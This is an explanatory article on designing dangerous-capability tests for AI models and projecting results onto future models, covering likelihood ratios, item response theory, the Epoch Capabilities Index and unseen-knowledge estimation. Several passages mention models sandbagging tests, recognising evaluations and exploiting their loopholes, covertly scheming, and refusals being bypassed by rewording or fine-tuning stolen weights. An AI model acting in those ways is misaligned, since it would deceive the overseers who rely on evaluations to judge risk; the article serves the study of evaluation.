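# Designing informative tests of dangerous AI capabilities and projecting their results onto future models

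## What a capability test can show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon, breaking into a defended computer network or carrying out AI research with little human help. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run others. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards, and whether to train a stronger one.

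Developers train a model on very large amounts of data and find out afterwards what it can do. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a company could therefore end up with a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design without having sought any of those skills. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they proposed testing for skills that could cause it before and during training as well as before release.

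The proposal has since become common practice. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Such frameworks typically name capability thresholds, the levels at which the company says stronger safeguards are needed.

Capability, what a model can do, differs from propensity, what it tends to do. For example, a model may have hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, scores knowledge and refusal separately, on the grounds that measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk, while a high refusal rate can hide the few answers that cause harm. Capability still matters in a model that refuses, because users can sometimes get round refusals by rewording a request, and a thief who copied the model could train it to stop refusing. Shevlane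 and colleagues therefore suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it doesn't behave as its developers intended.

### Two inferences

Testers cannot set the dangerous task itself, so they use proxy tasks that are safe and measurable, such as questions about laboratory work instead of building a weapon, or a simulated network instead of a real one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks to match, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the result triggers a response, such as withholding release. If it fails, the developer infers that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability.

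This first inference, from a finite set of tasks to an ability, is valid only if the list of threats is complete, no model can do the real task while failing the proxy, and the evaluators have brought out the model's best performance. The third condition depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and computing budget to bring out that performance. Much of this effort goes into the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test brought out and the best that anyone could have brought out.

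The second inference is from current models to future ones. Developers need it because a model can cause harm before its release, since a thief can steal it or the company may use it internally. They also need it to cover models developed between tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the dangerous level too.

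The procedure for successor models differs only in that evaluators look for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that should appear first and so give warning. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this kind of forecast, compared with three behind a judgment about an existing model, and argue that developers cannot currently justify several of the seven. In an early 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy similarly described capability evaluations as closer to snapshots of current performance than to guides to future capabilities.

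### What success proves and what failure leaves open

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that even tests of an existing model can set only a lower bound on its capability. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but if it fails, another team may later succeed with the same model by using better prompts, more fine-tuning or a new harness. This happened on one hacking benchmark, where a model's score rose more than tenfold. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might also pick up the missing pieces from material it reads while working. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached the limit of a model's capability.

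Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations should not be the main means of keeping AI safe. They write that a model's failure on a test is not, on its own, strong evidence that it lacks the capability. They make an exception for misuse by people, because testers then need only get more out of the model than attackers could, not find its true limit. Testers can have real advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without refusal training and the freedom to fine-tune it. The exception no longer holds if attackers obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and it looks doubtful against a well-resourced state. It also does not cover a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no tester had found, or might deliberately underperform on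 the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

A success proves only that the model can do the proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions of the same kind, but real attacks do not consist of such questions. And if the questions were in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memory of the answers. The asymmetry between success and failure is therefore strict only for the tasks themselves. For claims about danger in the world, both are uncertain evidence, and what matters is how much evidence each provides.

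### Weighing a result

Failure is evidence whenever a dangerous model would have been more likely than a harmless one to pass. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more likely. Bayes's theorem gives the exact form, with odds in place of probabilities:

odds of danger after the result = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is harmless. A result with a ratio of 1 doesn't change how likely we should think it is that the model is dangerous, while a ratio far above or below 1 changes it a lot. "Passing" here means succeeding at the dangerous task, so a pass is evidence that the model is dangerous.

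In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of a security company, Kaur (2026) calculates how much can be learned when a test meant to provoke harmful outputs produces none. If a model would respond harmfully to 1% of prompts, a test of 520 independent prompts has only about a 0.5% chance of producing no harmful responses, so getting none is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the same test produces none about 95% of the time, so the result does little to rule out a rate that low.

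Kaur reaches a similar conclusion to Barnett and Thiergart on the narrower question of whether a model could produce some output under any procedure. A reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of one divided by the false-positive rate, so a procedure with a 1% false-positive rate gives a ratio of 100. The ratio for a failure stays near 1 when the output is rare, no matter how many prompts the tester tries.

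To interpret a model's failure on a test, testers need to know how often the test would detect the capability in a model that has it. Kaur proposes that they measure this rate on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The measured rate will be too high if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, while the reference model does not.

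Barrett and colleagues applied this reasoning to a real argument. Google DeepMind had claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims at odds with its developers' intentions) because it did poorly on tests of stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). For each set of results, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in actual use. Most of the support was lost in the first inference, from performance on the tests to ability in actual use.

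The reviewers gave no numerical ratios in their main text because, they said, any figures would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, makes the general point that results with a shared cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent results. For example, twenty failures caused by one broken tool in the harness provide little more evidence than a single failure.

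### What makes a test informative

The usual way to compare two tests before running them is by how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected reduction is the uncertainty before the test minus the average uncertainty after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

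Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and can run one of two tests. On the easy test, 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass. On the hard test, those figures are 50% and 2%.

Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. On the easy test, 190 dangerous and 480 harmless models pass, so a model that passes has a 28% chance of being dangerous (190 in 670). Of the 330 that fail, 10 are dangerous, or 3%. On the hard test, 100 dangerous and 16 harmless models pass, so a model that passes has an 86% chance of being dangerous. But 100 of the 884 models that fail are also dangerous, so a model that fails still has an 11% chance of being dangerous.

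| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 95% | 50% |
| Harmless models that pass | 60% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.6 | 25 |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 1/8 | about 1/2 |
| Probability of danger after a pass (before: 20%) | 28% | 86% |
| Probability of danger after a fail (before: 20%) | 3% | 11% |
| Expected gain | about 0.08 bits | about 0.2 bits |

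The developer starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The hard test removes about 0.2 bits on average and the easy test about 0.08, so by this measure the hard test is more than twice as informative. A test can't increase uncertainty on average, but a single result can. A pass on the easy test leaves the developer less certain than before because it moves the probability from 20% to 28%, closer to an even chance.

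But a test that yields more bits is not always better, because bits count every shift in belief alike, whether or not it could affect a decision. By Kaur's standard, release is justified when the odds of danger are no higher than 1/R, where R is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a harmless one needlessly. If R is 20, the developer should release only if the probability of danger is below about 5%, so at 20% it holds the model back. A fail on the easy test would lower the probability to 3%, and the developer would release. The hard test yields more bits but is useless for this decision, because even a fail would leave the probability at 11%.

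If releasing a dangerous model is instead only as bad as withholding a safe one, the developer releases unless danger is more likely than not. Either result of the easy test leaves the probability of danger below one half, so only a pass on the hard test would stop the release. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad, a ratio Kaur gives as an example for a cautious regulator, neither test is enough to permit release.

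People who disagree about whether an evaluation is good often disagree about which decision it should serve. Open Philanthropy asked for tests that could rule serious risks in as well as out, which in the example means the hard test. A company that wants grounds for releasing a model needs something more like the easy test, and needs the model to fail it. Such grounds became harder to get in 2025. Nobody had shown that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, but Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released theirs with additional safeguards because testing could not rule it out.

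Easy tests also become less informative as models improve overall. Harmless models begin to pass as often as dangerous ones, so the likelihood ratio of a pass approaches 1. A test is called saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Test designers can use a related measure, called Fisher information, to choose individual questions that avoid this.

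The weak point of this arithmetic is its inputs. The example assumes the pass rates, but in reality there is no stock of dangerous models on which to measure them. A positive control is only a guess at what a dangerous model would look like, and the starting 20% is a judgement. The framework is still useful for identifying which number people disagree about. For example, Barnett and Thiergart's demand that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the real task means that 100% of dangerous models must pass. If that held, a single fail would rule out that a model is dangerous, whereas at 95% a fail divides the odds that it is dangerous by eight.

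### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Tests can overstate a model's usefulness. In one study in their survey, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed significant human work on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project. Tests can also miss dangers. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In another study, models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

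Test scores err in both directions, and by amounts that differ from task to task, so a regulator can't correct them by discounting every score or adding a margin. Someone has to measure the error case by case. The survey covers evidence published before December 2025, so its examples come from models that newer ones have since overtaken. But the reasons it gives for the errors, such as tests that measure something other than what they are meant to and uses that no tester foresaw, don't depend on the generation of model.

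Nine attempts to measure or narrow the gap follow. Four mainly concern the step from tasks to ability: choosing questions by how much they reveal, estimating how many theorems a model knows beyond those it was asked about, predicting behaviour too rare to appear in a test, and moving from exam questions to laboratory trials in biology. A fifth, on how much one model's score depends on the tester's effort, matters both for that step and for projecting results onto successors. The other four concern successors: the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, the research organisation METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, forecasts of scores for models not yet built, and Anthropic's attempt to keep a margin of warning before AI research becomes automated. Each has a method and numbers that outsiders can check and dispute, and each examines a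 quantity that the invented example assumed, either the chance that a dangerous model passes or how long a result stays true.

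## Choosing questions by how much they reveal: adaptive tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different tests. It estimates a test-taker's ability from the questions they got right, allowing for how hard each question is. For AI models, it can estimate the chance that a model of a given ability answers a given question correctly, which testers otherwise have to guess.

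The two-parameter version of the theory gives the chance of a correct answer, P, as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability. The question's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, measures how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. If a is 1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model two units above does so 88% of the time. If a is close to 0, strong and weak models do about equally well, so the question does little to distinguish them.

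Analysts estimate a and b by finding the values that best fit a table of many models' right and wrong answers. They can then place a new model on the scale using its answers to any selection of the questions. The calculation assumes that a model's answers are independent given the model's ability.

Some questions fix a model's position much better than others. The measure of this is the Fisher information,

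I = a²P(1 − P)

which for a given a is largest when P is one half. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a = 1. If it has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, each question provides 0.25 units of information, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 0.2. If it has a 99% chance on each, each question provides only 0.0099 units, so the total and the standard error are both about 1. An error that large could make a model that solves half of a set of questions look like one that solves nearly three quarters. Matching the precision of the first test would take about 2,500 questions this easy, or about 2,500 so hard that the model gets only 1% of them right. A steeper question, with a = 2, provides four times as much information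 at the model's own level, so 25 of them give the same precision as 100 questions with a = 1.

### Letting the answers pick the next question

The best questions for a model are therefore those near its own level, but that level is what the tester wants to find out. Adaptive testing solves this by starting every model on the same question and re-estimating the model's ability after each answer. The tester then picks the unused question that is most informative at the estimated ability, usually an easier one after a wrong answer and a harder one after a right one.

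Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried this on models still being trained, when developers test often and ability changes quickly. They estimated a and b for the questions in six standard tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, from the answers of 102 models on a public leaderboard. They left out the six models they planned to test and their close relatives. They then tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of the six models and compared adaptive testing with the common practice of drawing questions at random and calculating the percentage correct.

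They measured validity by using the result on one test to predict the model's rank on another test of the same ability, then counting how many places the prediction was off. They measured variance by adding up every rise and fall in the score between successive versions and dividing by the overall change from first to last. A perfectly steady climb scores about 1 on variance, and lower is better on both measures.

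| Questions per test | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptive questions did nearly as well as 500 random ones. Fifty adaptive questions did better than the full tests scored by percentage correct, with a rank error of 8.8 against 9.1 and a fluctuation of 6.5 against 23.8. The 23.8 is hard to trust, because random samples of 500 questions fluctuated less than the full tests did. The fluctuation measure divides by the overall change in score, so a few models whose scores hardly changed could inflate the average.

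With 100 random questions, scoring the answers by item response theory instead of percentage correct cut the rank error from 16.9 to 10.6, but the fluctuation only from 19.8 to 17.8. Choosing the questions adaptively then cut the fluctuation to 6.1. The adaptive tests also avoided faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, strong models fail as often as weak ones, so the question gets a low discrimination and is rarely chosen. On one benchmark whose errors other researchers had catalogued, the average number of mislabelled questions per hundred was 0.75 with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection.

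The reduction in questions is smaller on tests closer to dangerous capabilities. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same method to six safety tests and measured how well a few questions reproduced the full test's ranking of models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to biological weapons, 78 adaptively chosen questions out of 1,273 gave an agreement of 0.90. But 78 random questions gave 0.86, so most of the reduction was possible because the test is far longer than a ranking requires. On AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 harmful requests, six adaptive questions reached 0.91 and six random ones 0.73, but by 38 questions the gap had almost closed. Random selection did better on SafetyBench, reaching 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive method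 was still at 0.82 with 3,000.

Safety decisions also require more than agreement between rankings. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold gains little from learning that the model ranks third out of ten. It needs to place the model and the threshold on the same scale. Adaptive testing can help place the model, and it can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. When Hofmann and colleagues used this stopping rule, the test took about 20 questions early in one model's training and more than 80 midway through.

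### Linking tests of different difficulty

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the same formula to whole tests instead of single questions, because models' answers to individual questions are not available for many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Epoch developed with researchers at Google DeepMind and with DeepMind's funding. The model's capability, C, replaces its ability in the formula; each test has one difficulty, D, and one slope; and P is the model's score on the test as a fraction. The data covered 179 models and 38 tests but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs.

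Models that take several tests make it possible to compare models that took different ones. Suppose every test has a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on an old test and 27% on a new one, so the new test must be one unit harder. Model B takes only the new test and scores 50%. B is therefore one unit more capable than A, and the formula predicts that it would score 73% on the old test. With real data, the slopes are also unknown and each score is noisy, so one shared model isn't enough to link two tests. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four tests.

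Somebody has to choose the scale's zero and unit, because the links fix only relative distances. The predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if we stretch the whole scale and shrink the slopes to match. The paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

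A score of 150 has no meaning on its own. The scale is linear in the sense that a ten-point gap anywhere on it means the same change in the log-odds of success on a given test. Epoch AI estimates that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Ho and colleagues found that models' scores on their scale correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85), which is some evidence that the scale measures more than skill at exams.

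Slopes matter for whole tests as they do for single questions. Epoch compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points on the index to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty sharply but is useless for the rest, while WeirdML separates models less precisely over a wider range. The index only includes models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little Fisher information about ability.

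### One ability or several

All this assumes that a single number can describe what a model can do. The argument for this is that models that do well on one test mostly do well on others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, and a median of 0.90 between each test and the index, though the lowest was 0.46. But some of this agreement reflects the passage of time. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so tests with sparse results spread over many years show higher correlations, as Epoch AI points out. Someone comparing two models from the same month can't count on the tests agreeing as much.

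Models from different companies have different strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that requires understanding images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the coding advantage has persisted across most generations, while the gap in mathematics has narrowed to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These are modest differences in skills that every company is trying to improve. A dangerous skill may not stay as close to the general trend, particularly if one developer trained hard for it or removed the relevant material from its training data.

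An average can hide a large lead in one area. Suppose ten tests all have a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 50% on nine of them and 90% on the tenth, which tests hacking. The first nine tests alone give an ability estimate of 145, and the hacking test alone gives 167. When the slopes are equal, the standard estimate of a single ability is the value at which the expected average score equals the actual average. Here the actual average is 54%, which gives an estimate of 146.6. At 14 points a year, the model's hacking ability is about a year and a half ahead of its general level, but this raises its overall score by the equivalent of only six weeks of progress.

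If none of the ten tests concerned hacking, the overall score would not change. Of the 38 tests used in the paper, only Cybench was about hacking, and none was designed to measure knowledge useful for biological weapons. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field. A low index score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability.

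Choosing questions by their information can make this worse. Hofmann and colleagues first tried fitting a single ability across all six of their tests. One of their models, Amber-6.7B, scored lower on a truthfulness test as its training went on, but the single-ability fit showed it improving, because the fit gave most weight to the truthfulness questions that followed the general trend. When otherwise mediocre models answer a question well, this kind of analysis treats the question as noise and gives it a low discrimination, so an adaptive test skips it. But a tester looking for an unusual dangerous skill would want to ask such questions.

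Hofmann and colleagues settled on a separate scale for each test, and Epoch AI now offers something similar. Its *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimates capability only from tests in one field, and it needs at least two of them. The cybersecurity version adds tests that the general index doesn't use, so a model can have a cyber score without having a general one. In the example above, a second hacking test with the same result would give the model a hacking score of 167, which would make its hacking ability easy to see. For dangerous capabilities, then, the field-specific score is the main one to track. The general index is more useful as a check on it, because a large gap between the two is a reason to look more closely.

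The more ambitious alternative is to estimate several abilities at once. With two abilities, the term a(θ − b) becomes a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d, where a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each ability and d measures how hard it is overall. Many different pairs of abilities fit the same scores equally well, so the analyst has to add assumptions to choose between them, and more assumptions when the data are sparse. Hofmann and colleagues tried between two and five abilities within each test and found no consistent improvement in fit. Spagliardi and colleagues still see a need for several dimensions in safety testing because, for instance, a model may refuse direct requests for harmful help but follow malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads.

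### New kinds of model

In item response theory, a question's measured difficulty depends on which models took the test. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their values for each question hold for the models they sampled and are not properties of the question itself. This matters when a new kind of model appears, as in September 2024, when models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering became available. A calculation with many steps could be hard for earlier models and easy for these, while a question about an obscure fact stayed about as hard as before. Values fitted to the earlier models would then rank the two questions by difficulty in the wrong order for the new models, and an adaptive test that relied on those values would choose questions badly.

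Hofmann and colleagues calibrated Fluid Benchmarking only on models fresh from their initial training. That suited their purpose, but a developer testing a finished product would have to calibrate again. Calibration also needs answers from many models, which leaderboards can supply for a public test but not for a secret test of weapons knowledge that only a handful of models have taken. The tests that would gain most from careful measurement are therefore often the hardest to calibrate.

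Epoch refits all its estimates as new results arrive, so a model's index can shift even if its own scores haven't changed. This is harmless when the index is used to chart progress, but awkward when a rule depends on it. If a regulator required stronger safeguards above an index of 160, for example, a later fit could move a model across that threshold without anyone having tested it again. The regulator would have to either freeze the benchmark difficulties, which would then go out of date, or accept that the level of capability represented by 160 can change.

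The published margins of error don't cover this. Epoch gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, a range equal to about three months of progress. Epoch's calculation assumes that a single ability is enough to describe a model's performance and that a test is equally hard for every model of the same capability. Ho and colleagues add that elicitation also varied, because results from outside sources generally used different harnesses for different models.

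A different approach is to judge difficulty from the question itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses written scoring guides to rate how much each question demands of various abilities. According to *Scales++* (2025), the method has 18 guides, and a language model scores each question from 0 to 5 on each dimension, such as quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of natural science. The ratings don't depend on which models took the test, so they stay the same when a new kind of model appears, and analysts can rate questions that no model has answered correctly.

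Such ratings would be very useful for the second inference, from present models to later ones, if they predicted performance on unseen tasks, and *General Scales* reports that they do. Its predictor combines the demand levels with a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The paper claims high predictive power for individual questions, including those from tasks and tests not used to build the predictor. This is encouraging, and a stronger claim than either of the other methods makes. But the paper drew its material from common AI benchmarks, and predicting results on another benchmark is easier than predicting whether a model can help with a real attack. The dimensions are also broad. A single scale for knowledge of natural science covers both astronomy and virology, so it could fail to reveal that a model knows an unusual amount of virology.

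*General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI progress, objects that modelling assumptions set the intervals of Epoch's index, as they do for IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It adds that people design benchmarks around the models they have, so the measure changes along with the models. The objection is right about the units. Epoch itself warns that other quantities need not be linear in index points, so the next ten points could add much more danger than the last ten, or much less.

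### Questions hard enough to be useful

Item response theory can estimate a model's ability well only if some of the questions are near its level. Hofmann and colleagues note that questions which no model in the calibration sample answered correctly all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test soon gives these questions to a new model that is better than any in the sample, but it can't distinguish the questions that are merely hard from those far beyond the model. If the model answers every question correctly, raising its estimated ability always improves the fit, so the answers put no upper limit on the estimate. The final estimate then depends on the analyst's prior assumption about how abilities are distributed.

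The same problem weakens the method's claimed ability to separate models that have saturated a test. On a set of 1,000 hostile prompts, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models behaved safely more than 95% of the time, but the abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. If every prompt had a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the ability estimate would be about 0.16 for a model that was safe 95.7% of the time and about 1 for a model that was safe 99.9% of the time. The method can therefore tell these two models apart, but it can't place the second precisely because the estimate depends on a single failure in 1,000 prompts.

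At the other end of the scale, Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because so few models had done well on them. When every score is near zero, many combinations of difficulty and slope fit the data about equally well. Cybench was among the tests with mostly low scores. This makes early warning harder, because the difficulty of a dangerous task is least certain while models still fail at it, and by the time the estimate is good, several models can already do the task.

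Epoch keeps the index working by adding harder tests. *The Epoch Brief* for July 2026 from Epoch AI reports nine new tests in one month and 13 more after that, seven of which feed into the index. Test writers can keep finding harder problems for ordinary skills. They run out sooner for dangerous capabilities, because the next step beyond a difficult question about growing a pathogen would be a test that involves growing one.

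As a result, nobody knows where on the scale danger begins. The formula can give the pass rates that a likelihood ratio requires, but only for an ability whose place on the scale is known. If danger began at the difficulty of a question with a = 1, a model at that level would pass half the time and a model two units below it would pass 12% of the time, so a pass would multiply the odds of danger by about four. Testers could give specialists the same questions and issue a warning when a model reached their score, but a virologist also has laboratory skills that a written test doesn't measure, and a model with the same score may not have them.

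## Estimating what a model knows beyond the questions asked: how many theorems?

Item response theory rates a model only on the questions testers ask. The model may also know dangerous things that no question covers, and testers can't write a question for every fact in its training data. Ecologists face a similar problem in estimating how many species their traps have missed. Since the 1940s, statisticians have estimated that number from the catch, mainly from how many species were caught only once or twice.

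Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this method to language models. They asked nine models thousands of times to name mathematical theorems. They treated each theorem as a species and each answer as a catch, and estimated how many more theorems each model could have named.

### From catches to missing species

Suppose a tester asks a model for a theorem 1,000 times, and 50 of the answers name a theorem that came up only once. About 5% of further answers will then name something new. To see why, pick one of the 1,000 answers at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been new only if no other answer named the same theorem, which is true of 50 answers. The next answer is in almost the same position, so its chance of being new is about 5%.

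In general, the estimated chance that the next answer is a new item is f₁/n, where n is the number of answers so far and f₁ is the number of items that appeared exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park.

Good and Toulmin extended the idea in 1956 from the next answer to a whole new batch. If the new batch is t times as large as the old one, the expected number of new items is

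U(t) = t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

where f₂ is the number of items that turned up exactly twice, and so on. To derive it, take a theorem that we would expect to turn up λ times in the first batch. If the answers are independent, the chance that it is missing from the first batch but appears in the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the bracket gives t · e^(−λ)λ − t² · e^(−λ)λ²/2 + …. Here e^(−λ)λ is the chance that the theorem turns up exactly once in the first batch, and e^(−λ)λ²/2 is the chance that it turns up exactly twice. Adding up over all theorems gives the expected values of f₁, f₂ and the rest, which the tester can replace with the actual counts.

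Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) illustrate the series in *Estimating the number of unseen species* with the butterflies that the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped in Malaya over two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. For another two years of trapping, t is 1, and the series gives 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

For another four years, t is 2, and the series no longer gives a usable estimate. The powers of t now double from each term to the next, so the sum depends mostly on the species Corbet caught most often, which should be least informative about the ones he missed. His table has 15 counts covering 435 species. With all 15 terms the series predicts 8,388 new species, and with 14 it predicts minus 188,220.

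Cutting the series off early doesn't solve this, because the last term kept can still dominate. Orlitsky and colleagues instead cut it off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs. Stopping one term later tends to turn an overestimate into an underestimate, so the errors largely cancel. This amounts to multiplying each term by the chance that the cut-off comes at that term or later. In one version, the cut-off is the number of successes in k trials, each with a success chance of 1/(1 + t). With k = 8 and t = 2, Corbet's first term keeps 96% of its weight, the third 53% and the fifth 9%, and the estimate is a believable 136 new species. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of k, with six trials giving 112 species and ten giving 171.

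That version comes from the best-known use of the method, in which Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating Number of Unseen Species*, asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote. His known works total 884,647 words and contain 31,534 different ones, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. By the Good–Turing rule, about 1.6% of the words in a newly found play would therefore be new, meaning absent from the known works. A second body of work of the same length would contain about 11,460 new words, with an expected error below 150, according to Futility Closet's *What Needs More Words?* (2019).

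Efron and Thisted could estimate only a minimum for Shakespeare's whole vocabulary, which was 35,000 words beyond those he used. They could not estimate a maximum, because a word he would have used once in a thousand lifetimes of writing has almost no effect on the counts.

### Thirty thousand lists of theorems

Li and colleagues sent each model the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems and encouraging rare ones. They did the same for diseases, with 3,000 requests for 50 names each. To exclude invented theorems, they counted only those that appeared on Wikipedia, in MathSciNet (a database of mathematical publications) or on ProofWiki (a collection of proofs). They counted names that led to the same page as one theorem. For diseases, they used the Human Disease Ontology, a standard medical catalogue that lists synonyms under a single identifier, to exclude invented names and merge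 duplicates.

They then estimated how many new items would appear in 100 times as many answers. The seen-knowledge ratio is the number of items seen divided by the estimated total of seen and unseen items.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
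| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

According to the paper's summary, models typically express 20% to 50% of what they know, but seven of the nine ratios for theorems are above 50%. The estimates also change the ranking of models. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of the theorems it named were rare. Gemini 1.5 Flash named more diseases than DeepSeek-V3, but its estimated total is less than half of DeepSeek-V3's.

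Li and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, the models searched for medical papers and answered 340 biomedical questions, and the "species" were the subject keywords attached to the relevant papers. In the other, the models described 1,000 possible uses of language models, or 1,000 dream jobs for a language model. The ratio was about 25% for the searches, 11% for the questions and 23% for most models' open-ended ideas.

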